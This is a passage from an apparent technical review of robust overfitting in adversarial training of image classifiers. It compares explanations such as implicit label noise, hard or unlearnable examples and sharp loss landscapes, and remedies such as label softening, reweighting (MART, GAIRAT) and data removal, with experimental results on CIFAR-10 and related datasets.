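This implicit noise also differs from flipped labels in how it affects predictions. Dong, Liu and Shang give an example in which many identical images are all clearly cats until an attack reduces the true probability of "cat" to 90%. By their measure, 10% of the labels are now wrong, because labels drawn from the new probabilities would name another class 10% of the time. A model that fits the original labels perfectly is overconfident, but it still predicts "cat", the most likely class for every image, whereas fitting 10% random flips makes a model predict the wrong class for the flipped images.

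Their experiments provide better support than the theorem. They altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using attacks on an adversarially trained network with r = 16/255, and then applied ordinary training to this fixed set. Test error fell and later rose, which did not happen with the original images. Random noise of up to 80/255 caused no such rise, although it made the test error about as high. The overfitting therefore doesn't require an adversary that adapts during training, and large perturbations alone don't cause it. But the attack may have added patterns of other classes that only a network can detect, without changing what the picture shows. Whether this changes the true label depends on who decides what the true label is.

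Dong, Liu and Shang also predicted double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. In ordinary training, this often requires a lot of label noise. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a fixed learning rate, a large network's robust test error fell again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network's error only fell and then rose, while a small network's kept falling. They conclude that robust overfitting is the early part of double descent. These results fit their account but don't show that label noise is the cause.

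### Correcting the labels

If the copied labels are too confident, a natural remedy is to replace them. Dong, Liu and Shang first train a network adversarially and use its predictions to label the altered images for a second network. The new label is

λ · (first network's probabilities, softened) + (1 − λ) · (original label).

A temperature T controls the softening, and values above 1 make the probabilities more even. T and λ are chosen to give the best predicted probabilities on attacked validation images, which for CIFAR-10 gave T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. With this λ, if the softened prediction for an altered cat image is 60% cat and 30% dog, the new label is 68% cat and 24% dog.

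The table shows robust accuracy in percent under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, first at the best epoch and then at the last. The middle column uses T = 2 and λ = 0.5, values from earlier work.

| Data set | Original labels | Fixed softening | Chosen softening |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.4 / 41.4 | 48.8 / 46.3 | 49.1 / 48.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.8 / 19.8 | 25.8 / 23.6 | 26.4 / 26.2 |
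| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.2 / 15.4 | 17.9 / 17.2 | 18.3 / 18.4 |

The corrected labels almost eliminated the drop in robust accuracy late in training. On CIFAR-10, they raised robust accuracy by more than seven points at the last epoch but by less than two at the best epoch, so the gain is much smaller with well-timed early stopping. The method also requires training two networks.

In principle, the same formula could repair ordinary labeling errors. If someone had labeled a cat as a dog and the first network gave "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, the new label would be 72% cat and 24% dog. This works only if the first network hasn't memorized the mistake, so it could matter a great deal when its training stops.

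*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) separates two benefits of changing the labels. New labels can give the network more accurate guidance, and they can make the task easier to learn. The second benefit would exist even without label noise, so better results with new labels don't prove that the old ones were wrong. Easier learning may also help explain why *NoiLin*, which adds wrong labels on purpose, can benefit adversarial training. If the wrong labels change from one pass over the data to the next, their average effect is that of a softened label.

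Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, offer more evidence for implicit noise. Under ERM with correct labels, the size of the gradient can fall to zero by the end of training, whereas with many wrong labels it grows as the network memorizes them. In their adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the gradient also grew after the learning rate dropped, just as robust test accuracy began to fall behind. Other causes could produce this similarity between the two training curves.

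Their method softens labels with a running average of the network's own predictions, so it doesn't need a separately trained first network. It reached up to 56.4% robust accuracy and narrowed the gap between training and test to as little as 0.4 points. They also tried spreading a little probability evenly over all the classes. This would be enough if overconfidence were the only problem, but it reduced robust overfitting only slightly, so which classes receive the extra probability seems to matter.

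## Do noisy and hard examples cause robust overfitting?

In robust overfitting, a network keeps improving on its training data while it gets worse on new data. This happens even on standard benchmarks with their original labels, and researchers disagree about why. The pattern looks like something wrong labels would cause, and flipping labels on purpose makes it worse, as the previous section described.

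### The drop after the learning rate falls

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the effect in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In their main example, they trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept shrinking. In ordinary training, test performance usually keeps improving slowly, so engineers tend to train for as long as they can.

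They found the same pattern on four data sets. The table gives robust test accuracy (%) at the best epoch and at the end of training. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Data set | Limit on each pixel's change | Limit on the total change |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0 / 54.4 | 74.8 / 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8 / 48.6 | 71.6 / 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1 / 21.4 | 43.2 / 37.5 |
| ImageNet | 37.3 / 14.5 | 37.0 / 5.2 |

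The ImageNet drops are the largest but the least certain. Rice and colleagues got them by continuing to train publicly released models, and the final accuracy under the pixel limit varied by about nine points.

The sudden cut in the learning rate is not the whole cause of robust overfitting. Lowering the rate more gradually made the curves smoother, but they still declined, and their peaks were lower.

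The finding also changed how people judged earlier progress. The published robust accuracy of 56.6% for TRADES, which had seemed a clear advance over plain adversarial training, came from a network saved soon after the first learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain adversarial training reached 57.7% on the same architecture and against the same attack when they stopped it early. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from newer algorithms. They picked the best epoch using the test images, but in a separate check on a smaller network, choosing it with 1,000 held-out images gave almost the same accuracy (53.1% compared with 53.3%).

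Other standard remedies for overfitting did worse. On that smaller network, penalizing large parameters gave a final accuracy of 44.8%, blending pairs of images 50.9%, and masking random patches 51.2%. Only adding more data clearly improved on early stopping. With 500,000 extra images labeled by an ordinary classifier, the best epoch reached 59.8%.

### How far the problem persists

Robust overfitting still appears in the standard setup. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports it on CIFAR-10 and finds it less pronounced at a perturbation budget of r = 2/255 than at larger ones. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) compares the best and last epochs of ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. With plain adversarial training, the network lost robustness on 10.2% of the test images between those epochs and gained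 it on 3.3%, a net loss of about seven points. With TRADES, the net loss was 3.6 points.

Larger networks don't prevent robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues trained networks of many widths and found the wider ones more robust at both the best and the last epoch, but the gap between the two epochs remained. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) measured a drop on CIFAR-10 of 7.9 points for ResNet-18 and 8.2 points for the much larger WRN-34-10.

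More data helps more than a larger network does. In the experiment with 500,000 extra images, robust accuracy fluctuated late in training but did not decline steadily. Researchers have since used generative models to produce much larger numbers of extra training images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that greatly enlarging the training set, with real or generated images, significantly raises accuracy both with and without an attack. Robust overfitting is therefore probably most serious for networks trained only on a limited original data set.

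### The rival explanations

Each row of the table pairs an explanation with an experiment that tested it.

| Suspected cause | What the experimenters did | Effect on robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident labels | Softened the training targets | The drop shrank from 7.7 points to 1.0 |
| Hard examples | Trained on only the easiest or hardest images | None with the easiest, severe with the hardest |
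| Some examples with small losses | Removed examples by loss | It ended without small-loss examples but not without large-loss ones |
| Images beyond the network's capacity | Varied their share of the data | It grew with their share |
| Too little data | Added 500,000 images | The steady decline disappeared |
| Sharp loss landscape | Disturbed the parameters during training | The drop shrank from 5.9 points to 0.4 |
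| Exact fitting itself | Removed all noise from a linear problem | It remained |

Many of these remedies work, which makes the cause harder to identify, because any method that keeps the network from fitting its training data too closely might reduce the drop, whichever explanation is right.

### Overconfident labels

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) attribute robust overfitting to the usual practice of assigning each image to one class with a probability of 1. Much like Dong, Liu and Shang in their theory of implicit label noise, they argue that such labels are too confident for some of the altered images, even if the labels in the data set are right. If the network memorizes these overconfident labels late in training, it becomes less robust on new images.

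Some forms of adversarial training can memorize wrong labels. When Dong, Xu and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one, TRADES still fitted nearly all of them under attack, but plain adversarial training could not. They attribute this failure to its unstable gradient. A tiny change in the parameters can produce a different attack and shift an example's gradient by up to 2rK, where K measures how quickly the gradient changes with the input. Including the loss on unaltered images early in training fixed the problem. The same instability may help explain why plain adversarial training leaves some wrong labels unfitted.

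Two findings have been offered as evidence that doubtful labels cause robust overfitting. First, robust overfitting disappeared at small perturbation budgets, where an attack is less likely to make an image ambiguous. Second, two networks with different random initializations ranked the training images by loss in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so difficulty seems to be a property of the data. However, we would also expect both findings if the difficult images were correctly labeled and simply hard.

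Their remedy keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image, weighting the old average 90% and the new prediction 10%, and penalizes the network for moving far from this average. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under plain adversarial training fell from 52.6% at its best epoch to 44.9% at the end. With the penalty, it fell only from 55.8% to 54.8%. Under AutoAttack, the penalty raised final accuracy from 41.8% to 49.6%.

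Two of their comparisons help narrow down the cause. Spreading a little probability evenly over all classes still left a drop of 4.8 points, in line with what Yu, Li and colleagues found. To filter out suspicious labels, they also tried co-teaching, in which two networks each choose the examples the other trains on. This cut the drop to 0.8 points, but its best accuracy was 1.4 points below that of plain adversarial training. They attribute the lower accuracy to the loss of training data.

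### Hard examples

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their loss under attack, averaged over training. They trained ResNet-18 on 10,000 images at a time, with equal numbers from each class. Robust test accuracy declined with random images but not with the easiest ones. With the hardest images, overfitting was worse and training failed to produce a robust network.

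They saw a similar pattern when they trained on all 50,000 images. The network fitted the easy images first. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the hardest groups as robust test error rose. The timing fits their explanation, but many other things also change late in training.

The hardest images included some that were ambiguous or had the wrong label, so this experiment can't separate hard examples from outliers. Their two main theorems don't separate them either, because "hard" means something different in each. The first covers a linear classifier and clusters of correctly labeled points, where a hard cluster lies close to the other class. Training on a harder cluster gives a higher robust test error, and the difference grows with r. The second covers nonlinear models and measures difficulty by label noise, meaning how unpredictable the label is for a given input. It shows that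 a network that fits noisier data closely must have an output that changes more steeply somewhere. In their networks, an estimated upper limit on this steepness was 39 times as high after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest.

Discarding the hard images would be wasteful. Liu and colleagues added images from easiest to hardest and found that the extra data improved robust accuracy, but only if they stopped training early.

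### Examples with small losses

Hard or mislabeled examples don't seem to cause robust overfitting through their high losses. Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and removed examples with large losses at epoch 100, just before robust accuracy normally begins to decline, but it still fell significantly. The decline disappeared when they instead left out examples with small losses from the start of training.

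This is strong evidence against a simple outlier account, but it doesn't rule out hard examples as a cause. Yu and colleagues separated the examples whose loss was already small before epoch 100 from those whose loss became small later, and found that the second group caused most of the overfitting. The examples in that group were among the harder ones until the network learned them. Liu and colleagues may therefore be describing some of the same examples at an earlier stage. A mislabeled example would also have a small loss once the network had memorized its label.

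Leaving out small-loss examples would also limit overfitting regardless of which examples caused it. Once an example's loss falls below the threshold, it stops influencing training, so the network is no longer pushed to fit it more closely. In the remedy that Yu and colleagues built on this result, the threshold for CIFAR-10 was a loss of 1.5. An image falls below that once the network gives the right class a probability of 22%, so "small-loss" includes many images that the network has barely learned.

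Their results also show that a flat accuracy curve does not prove that a remedy works. One version of the remedy scaled every small loss up to the threshold. Its robust accuracy under projected gradient descent stayed at 56.9% until the end of training, but its best robust accuracy under AutoAttack was only 28.1%, compared with 48.0% for plain adversarial training.

The large-loss result is hard to reconcile with the success of co-teaching, which also removes high-loss examples. Co-teaching updates its choice of examples throughout training, whereas Yu and colleagues removed examples in specific loss ranges at epoch 100. That difference may matter, but neither paper compares the two procedures directly.

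### Images that a network cannot learn robustly

For each type of network, Lee and Chung trained 60 models on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random starting points. They took each model at its best epoch, attacked all 50,000 training images with r = 8/255, and counted the images that every model got wrong. They call these images robustly unlearnable.

| Network, from smallest to largest | Wrong in all 60 models | Right in all 60 models |
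|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

At least 3,658 of the images that every ResNet-18 got wrong were classified correctly by at least one WRN-34-10. Lee and Chung conclude that the images need features that a smaller network can't represent under attack, and that they are not corrupt. The paper prints the same two totals for WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-100, so one pair may be a copying error, but the WRN-28-10 figures show the same trend. An image is excluded from the first column if even one of the 60 models gets it right, so the smaller count doesn't mean that larger networks learn all the others reliably.

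The number of unlearnable images depends as much on the size of the attack as on the size of the network. For ResNet-18, 38 images were unlearnable at r = 2/255, 642 at 4/255, and 7,865 at 10/255. This gives another explanation for why overfitting is weak or absent at small budgets, one that doesn't depend on doubtful labels.

Their theory shows how correctly labeled images could do this damage. Each input has several patches. One patch contains a signal that reveals the class, and the others contain random noise. In most examples the signal is a feature u, and in a few it is a feature v that the network cannot detect. The network's output is the sum of its filters' cubed responses to the patches, so a filter that already responds strongly to something learns it faster.

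During training, the network first learns u. The ordinary examples then have small losses and little influence on further training. The examples with v still have high losses, and since the network can't detect v, it can only reduce those losses by memorizing the noise in those inputs. An attacker can then add the memorized noise to a new input to outweigh the signal. Lee and Chung prove that the robust test error approaches zero without any v examples, but that even a handful of them can keep it near one half or higher, although every test input contains u.

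The proof relies on a somewhat artificial adversary that can alter only the signal patch during training but can alter everything at test time. Real adversarial training also attacks the noise, which should make memorized noise less useful to the network. Lee and Chung argue that a failure under a restricted training attack shows the problem is intrinsic, but the restriction may also make the failure more likely.

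Their experiments on real images are more persuasive. When they replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a CIFAR-10 training set with unlearnable ones, robust overfitting worsened as the share rose. They also shuffled the labels of only the 5,217 unlearnable images. ResNet-18 still fitted almost all of these labels under attack, and its robust test accuracy followed nearly the same curve as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of as many learnable images did serious damage. ResNet-18 therefore seems to learn nothing useful from the correct labels on the unlearnable images, and fitting them does about as much harm as fitting random ones.

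However, the number of unlearnable images can't be the whole explanation. WRN-34-10 has 70% fewer of them than ResNet-18, yet Yu and colleagues found that it overfits just as much. Perhaps a larger network memorizes its unlearnable images more thoroughly. It is also unclear why removing large-loss examples at epoch 100 didn't help, since these should have included the unlearnable images. Removing exactly those 5,217 images at epoch 100 would be a useful test.

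### Why a confident teacher can do harm

Lee and Chung mainly studied adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns to match a robust teacher's predictions on attacked images. A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student, and their theory suggests why. If the teacher gives each of two classes a probability of one half on an unlearnable image, a student that does the same already matches it and has nothing to memorize. If the teacher is confident, its prediction acts like a hard label and pushes the student to memorize noise.

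They measured a teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images by the entropy of its predictions, which is 0 for a fully confident prediction and 2.3 for one spread evenly over ten classes. The table shows four teachers of a ResNet-18 student at r = 8/255.

| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Entropy on unlearnable images | Student's robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
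| A | 56.9 | 1.91 | 55.5 |
| B | 64.2 | 1.58 | 53.5 |
| C | 73.7 | 0.87 | 44.4 |
| D | 63.4 | 0.20 | 41.9 |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. At r = 2/255, where hardly any images are unlearnable, the four students were within two points of each other.

In another comparison, students learned through five distillation methods from a very confident teacher that had trained on 100 million generated images. They lost an average of 7.2 points between their best and last epochs, while students of a less confident teacher lost 0.5. Generated data can make a teacher robust without preventing overfitting in the smaller network that learns from that teacher.

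These teachers differ in many ways, and one that is uncertain about unlearnable images may be less confident about other images too. Softening a single teacher's predictions on only the unlearnable images would isolate the effect. The result partly supports the overconfident-label account, because it shows that less confident targets help. But they help for a different reason here, which is that the student lacks the capacity to learn the image even if its true class is clear.

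### Explanations that need no outliers

According to *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, the cause of robust overfitting is still debated, but many researchers believe that the training sets are too small. Earlier theory showed that robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning, and the benefit of extra images fits this view. But sample size can't be the only factor, because Liu and colleagues found no decline when they trained on only the 10,000 easiest images, a fifth of the data.

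Another explanation is a sharp loss landscape, in which a small change in the parameters raises the loss a great deal. Dong, Xu and colleagues compared four measures of a network's complexity and found that flatness was the most reliable predictor of the gap between robust training and test accuracy. Yu and colleagues tested a remedy that, before each training step, shifts the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on small-loss examples. Under AutoAttack, ResNet-18's accuracy drop on CIFAR-10 fell from 5.9 points to 0.4, and its best accuracy rose from 48.0% to 50.7%. On SVHN, the drop fell only from 4.7 points to 2.1. Sharpness may itself result from memorizing difficult examples, in which case it would not explain how the overfitting starts.

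The clearest proof that robust overfitting doesn't require noise comes from Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. In their regression problem, every label equals θ\*·x exactly, where θ\* is a vector of length 1. The attacker may change x only in directions that leave the true answer unchanged. Let a be the model's error along θ\*, and let b be the length of the part of its parameter vector that points in other directions. The expected squared error under attack is

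a² + (1 + r²)b² + r · √(8/π) · b · √(a² + b²).

The ordinary error is a² + b², which weights a and b equally, but the attack gives b more weight. A penalty on large parameters shrinks b but increases a, so it can make the model more robust even though its ordinary error rises and it no longer fits the data exactly.

For example, suppose there are twice as many input variables as training examples and r = 0.4. In the limit of large data sets, the smallest parameter vector that fits every point has a² = b² = 0.25. The ordinary error is 0.50 and the error under attack is 0.77. Adding a penalty of 0.2 times the squared length of the parameter vector raises a² to 0.33 and lowers b² to 0.19. The ordinary error rises slightly to 0.52, but the error under attack falls to 0.75. This gain is small, but noise can't explain it because the data contain none.

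Donhauser and colleagues found the same effect in linear classification with adversarial training. Ordinary attacks with r = 0.1 created implicit label noise by pushing about 8% of the training points across the true boundary, which made their labels wrong. When the researchers restricted the attacks so that no point could cross, robust overfitting continued and the robust error was about the same. They suspect that fitting every point with a wide margin forces the model to use many irrelevant inputs, each of which an attacker can exploit.

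Flipping some training labels lowered the robust error of the researchers' unpenalized classifier, because the classifier could no longer fit every point. A well-chosen penalty lowered the error more. These results are for linear models, but the researchers also saw a benefit from early stopping in shallow neural networks trained on a cleaned set of handwritten ones and threes.

Newer theory deals with exact fitting when the labels do contain noise. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, consider a model whose output changes by at most L per unit of input. If σ² is the unavoidable noise in the labels and t is the average squared error on unaltered training data, the gap between robust test error and robust training error is at least

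σ² − (√t + Lr)².

With σ² = 0.25, t = 0.04 and Lr = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16. Reducing training error below the noise level must therefore create a gap. But the guaranteed gap shrinks as r grows and disappears when σ = 0, so the formula can't explain why larger budgets cause more overfitting or why the effect occurs on clean data. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) also studies whether exact fitting harms robustness, and notes that some methods fit every training point and still achieve the best possible rate of ordinary error.

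### How much can wrong labels explain?

In the flipped-label experiments by Chen, Wang and colleagues, described in the previous section, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 7.5 points after the best epoch with the original labels and by 17.7 points with 20% of the labels flipped. As a rough estimate, each percentage point of flipped labels therefore added about half a point to the drop. At that rate, about 15% of the original labels would have to be wrong to cause the whole 7.5-point drop.

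The true error rate must be much lower. Ordinary networks agree with about 95% of CIFAR-10's test labels, so no more than about 5% of the labels are wrong, unless the mistakes follow a pattern that a network can learn. A 5% error rate would explain about 2.5 of the 7.5 points. This estimate assumes that the drop grows in proportion to the number of wrong labels, but going from 20% to 40% flipped labels hardly increased it, so the first few percent may do more harm than estimated.

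However, real labeling mistakes probably do less harm than random label flips, as Paleka and Sanyal's comparison with human annotators suggested. Lee and Chung's shuffling test also suggests this, since a wrong label seems hardly worse than a correct one when the network can't learn the image robustly.

Accuracy on unaltered images is further evidence against wrong labels as the cause of robust overfitting. In the ResNet-18 experiment by Dong, Xu and colleagues, this accuracy rose from 83.8% to 84.8% while robust accuracy fell by nearly eight points. When Chen, Wang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, both accuracies fell. Heavy label noise also harms predictions on unaltered images, whereas robust overfitting on the original labels mainly makes correct predictions easier for an attack to overturn.

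Wrong labels therefore probably cause a minority of the robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, although they could easily cause most of it on a data set where a fifth of the labels are wrong. Overconfident labels on attacked images could account for a larger share, but the success of softened targets doesn't prove this, because softened targets also reduce the need to fit images the network can't learn. Outliers cause harm in divergence-based DRO because they get extra weight, but even a correctly labeled image with normal weight can cause robust overfitting if the network has to memorize it.

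## Should adversarial training stress hard examples or discount them?

Ordinary adversarial training gives every image the same weight. If a network can learn only some images robustly, equal weights may be wasteful, so researchers have tried both raising and lowering them. Some raise the weight of images that the network gets wrong or nearly wrong, because those images show where the decision boundary needs improvement. Others delete largely the same images, because the network may only be able to memorize them.

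### Raising the weight of misclassified images

Yisen Wang and colleagues introduced MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) in 2020. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the experiment that motivated it. An adversarially trained network classified 87% of its training images correctly. When the researchers switched off the attack for the other 13% during training, robustness fell sharply, but it changed little when they did the same for an equal number of correctly classified images.

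This result is weaker support for stressing hard images than it seems. The misclassified images stayed in the training set unaltered, so the network still had to fit them, but not perturbed versions of them. The experiment therefore shows that fitting hard images without attacking them does harm. Showing that the network needs those images would require deleting them from the training set.

For an original image x with label y and an attacked version x′, MART minimizes

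−log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′)) + β · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)),

where p_k is the network's probability for class k. The first term is the usual loss under attack. The second penalizes confidence in the strongest wrong class. The third penalizes predictions that change under attack, and its factor 1 − p_y(x) is largest for images that the network gets wrong even without an attack. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the original setting as β = 6.

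Wrong labels matter less in the third term than its weights suggest, because the term penalizes only differences between the predictions with and without the attack, whatever the recorded label. The second term is more of a problem because it roughly doubles the influence of a mislabeled image that the network confidently assigns to its true class.

### Counting the steps an attack needs

In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every attacked image. Late in training, the network already classifies most images correctly under attack, and they attribute robust overfitting to these images outweighing the few it still gets wrong.

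Their method, GAIRAT, estimates how close an image is to the decision boundary by running projected gradient descent (PGD) for K steps and counting the steps, κ, at which the network still classifies it correctly. The image's weight is then proportional to

½ · [1 + tanh(b + 5(1 − 2κ/K))].

With K = 10 and b = 0, as in the main tests, the weight is almost 1 for an image that the network misclassifies before the attack begins, 0.5 for one with κ = 5, and 0.00005 for one that it still classifies correctly after all ten steps. Training starts with equal weights because κ is not very informative until the decision boundary has taken shape.

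A mislabeled image has κ = 0 and gets full weight if the network recognizes its true class. Zhang and colleagues write that one might discard misclassified images far from the boundary as outliers, but that they "do not consider outliers". In the earlier example of 1,000 points, the model misclassifies the 20 mislabeled points and the 50 rare ones. If the 930 ordinary points remain correctly classified through all ten steps, GAIRAT gives the mislabeled points 29% of the weight and the rare group 71%.

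The first results looked excellent. The table shows robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 for a large network, WRN-32-10, at the best and last epochs. The stronger version of PGD takes 40 steps from each of five random starting points.

| Method | 20-step PGD | Stronger PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.0 / 46.7 | 51.3 / 46.1 |
| GAIRAT | 57.8 / 53.8 | 55.6 / 50.3 |

There were already reasons to doubt GAIRAT. Under 20-step PGD, its accuracy fell 4.1 points after its best epoch, compared with 5.2 for adversarial training. Under the stronger version, GAIRAT lost 5.3 points and adversarial training lost 5.2, so GAIRAT no longer reduced robust overfitting. Zhang and colleagues also tested a smaller network against an attack by Carlini and Wagner that compares the network's class scores directly, and accuracy fell to around 40% with both methods.

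### What better attacks found

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT and modified the attack to multiply the network's class scores by ten before computing the gradient. This lowered GAIRAT's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 53.8% to 43.9%. Under a stronger PGD attack, it fell to 43.3%, almost three points below the worst result for ordinary adversarial training.

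The same change weakened the attack against ordinary adversarial training, whose accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 46.7% to 52.6%. The most damaging scale differs between networks, so an evaluator has to search for it on each one.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, tested both reweighting methods against a wider set of attacks, including Square and RayS, which use only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

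| Method | 10-step PGD | 1,000-step PGD | Square | RayS | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.1 | 51.0 | 56.2 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| GAIRAT | 59.5 | 59.3 | 42.0 | 44.2 | 32.3 |
| TRADES | 52.6 | 51.8 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| MART | 53.8 | 53.4 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 46.6 |

GAIRAT's seven-point lead becomes a sixteen-point deficit. MART leads TRADES, the method it most resembles, by about one point under PGD but trails it by two under AutoAttack. MART still trailed when methods were trained with the same 500,000 extra images, reaching 56.3% under AutoAttack compared with 59.5% for a method based on TRADES.

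Zhang and colleagues reported one competitive AutoAttack result, 59.6%, after adding their weights to that TRADES-based method. The gain is only 0.1 points, and this version barely reweights images. It trains on two attacked copies of each image, one from PGD with weight ω and one from the Carlini–Wagner attack with weight 1 − ω. An image that resists PGD therefore keeps its full influence through the other copy.

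### How an attack can fail on a vulnerable network

Multiplying every class score by ten can't change a prediction, because the highest score stays the highest. It changes only PGD's search direction. PGD follows the gradient of the usual loss, which means lowering the right class's score and raising each wrong class's score in proportion to that class's probability.

Suppose a cat photograph has a score of 1 for "cat", 0.8 for "dog" and 0 for each of eight other classes. "Dog" could easily overtake "cat", but it has only 17% of the probability, while the other eight classes together have 62%. So almost four fifths of the upward push goes to classes that are far behind. If the scores are multiplied by ten, more than 99% of the push goes to "dog".

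GAIRAT probably encourages such narrow gaps between scores. Once an image survives ten steps of PGD, it loses nearly all its weight, so training does little to raise the correct class's score further. The count κ is also equally high for a safe image and for one on which PGD is searching in a poor direction, so GAIRAT can give little weight to an image that a better attack would fool. This explanation goes beyond what the experiments tested. Hitaj and colleagues attribute the effect more generally to gradient masking, in which the gradients give an attacker little useful information, and they say the larger scale restores those gradients.

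Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 10 doesn't expose the problem, since it lowered GAIRAT's accuracy by only 0.2 points. A better check is to compare PGD with an attack that uses no gradients, such as Square. Such an attack has less information and normally does less damage than PGD, as Square did against ordinary adversarial training. Against GAIRAT, however, Square did far more damage than 1,000 steps of PGD.

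### Removing the images that networks learn unreliably

Dong, Liu and Shang took the opposite approach. They scored each training image by its learning stability:

(number of epochs in which the network classifies the attacked image correctly) / (total number of epochs).

They averaged the resulting rankings over ten training runs and called the lowest-ranked images low-quality. Many of these images looked ambiguous, and some seemed to fit their labels poorly, but on inspection they didn't seem to be simply mislabeled. They also tended to lie near the decision boundary and to have a low predicted probability for their label, so they are largely the images that GAIRAT and MART stress.

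They then removed images and retrained from scratch. With plain adversarial training, they could remove the lowest-ranked 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet and lose less than one point of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Removing the same number of images at random lowered robust accuracy much more. On CIFAR-10, removing a small share of the lowest-ranked images slightly raised it.

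Removing low-stability images from CIFAR-10 eliminated robust overfitting, once about 30% of the training images were gone for plain adversarial training or 50% for TRADES. The overfitting usually persisted when random images were removed instead, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the effect. The experiment can't distinguish wrong labels from valid images that exceed the network's capacity, because both can have low stability.

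The result here also depended on the attack. Under PGD, removing 20% of the images appeared to lower robust accuracy by about two points, but under Square and RayS it made no clear difference. An evaluator who relied on PGD would have concluded that the low-quality images were useful.

Removing the less stable examples reduces accuracy on unaltered images. In ordinary training, the less stable half of CIFAR-10 produced a more accurate network than the more stable half. Dong, Liu and Shang therefore present removal as a way to study adversarial training and advise against using it as a competing method. Ranking the examples by stability also takes a lot of computation, since it required ten complete adversarial training runs.

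### One objective for attacks, small samples and corrupted data

Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, combine three kinds of protection in what they call holistic robust (HR) training. In the notation used here, the ambiguity set is

{ Q : some P′ satisfies M_r(P̂, P′) ≤ ε and KL(P′ ‖ Q) ≤ ρ }.

M_r(P̂, P′) is the smallest share of the data that must move farther than r to turn P̂ into P′. The adversary can therefore move every input by up to r, replace a fraction ε of the data with anything, and then reweight the result within a KL radius of ρ. The reweighting allows for sampling error, the chance difference between a finite training set and the distribution it came from. When ε = ρ = 0, the objective is ordinary adversarial training.

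The worst case has a simple form. The adversary takes a fraction ε of the weight from the examples with the lowest losses under attack and puts it on the point with the largest possible loss. In practice, Bennouna and colleagues use the highest loss in the current batch. The KL step then multiplies each weight by a factor proportional to

1/(η − ℓ),

where ℓ is the loss under attack and η is a threshold above the highest loss. (The exponential weights of the earlier KL adversary don't appear because this divergence takes its two distributions in the opposite order.)

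The table applies these rules to the 1,000-point example, treating the stated losses as losses under attack and all the points as one batch.

| Objective | 20 mislabeled | 50 rare | 930 ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2% | 5% | 93% |
| HR, ε = 0.02, ρ = 0 | 4% | 5% | 91% |
| HR, ε = 0, ρ = 0.1 | 15% | 6% | 79% |
| HR, ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.1 | 19% | 6% | 76% |
| Trimming the worst 2% | 0% | 5% | 95% |

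HR training is pessimistic about corruption, whereas trimming is optimistic. If both are set to assume that 2% of the data are corrupt, HR training doubles the weight on the wrong labels and trimming removes them. Pessimism makes sense if someone may have deleted difficult cases, because the clean distribution would then be harder than the recorded one. It is a strange choice if the corruption consists of added wrong labels.

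The guarantee concerns the size of the loss, not the quality of the model. If less than a fraction ε of the training data is corrupt and the test attack stays strictly within the allowed limit, the HR loss is at least as large as the test loss under attack, for every setting of the parameters at once, with probability at least

1 − e^(−ρn + constant).

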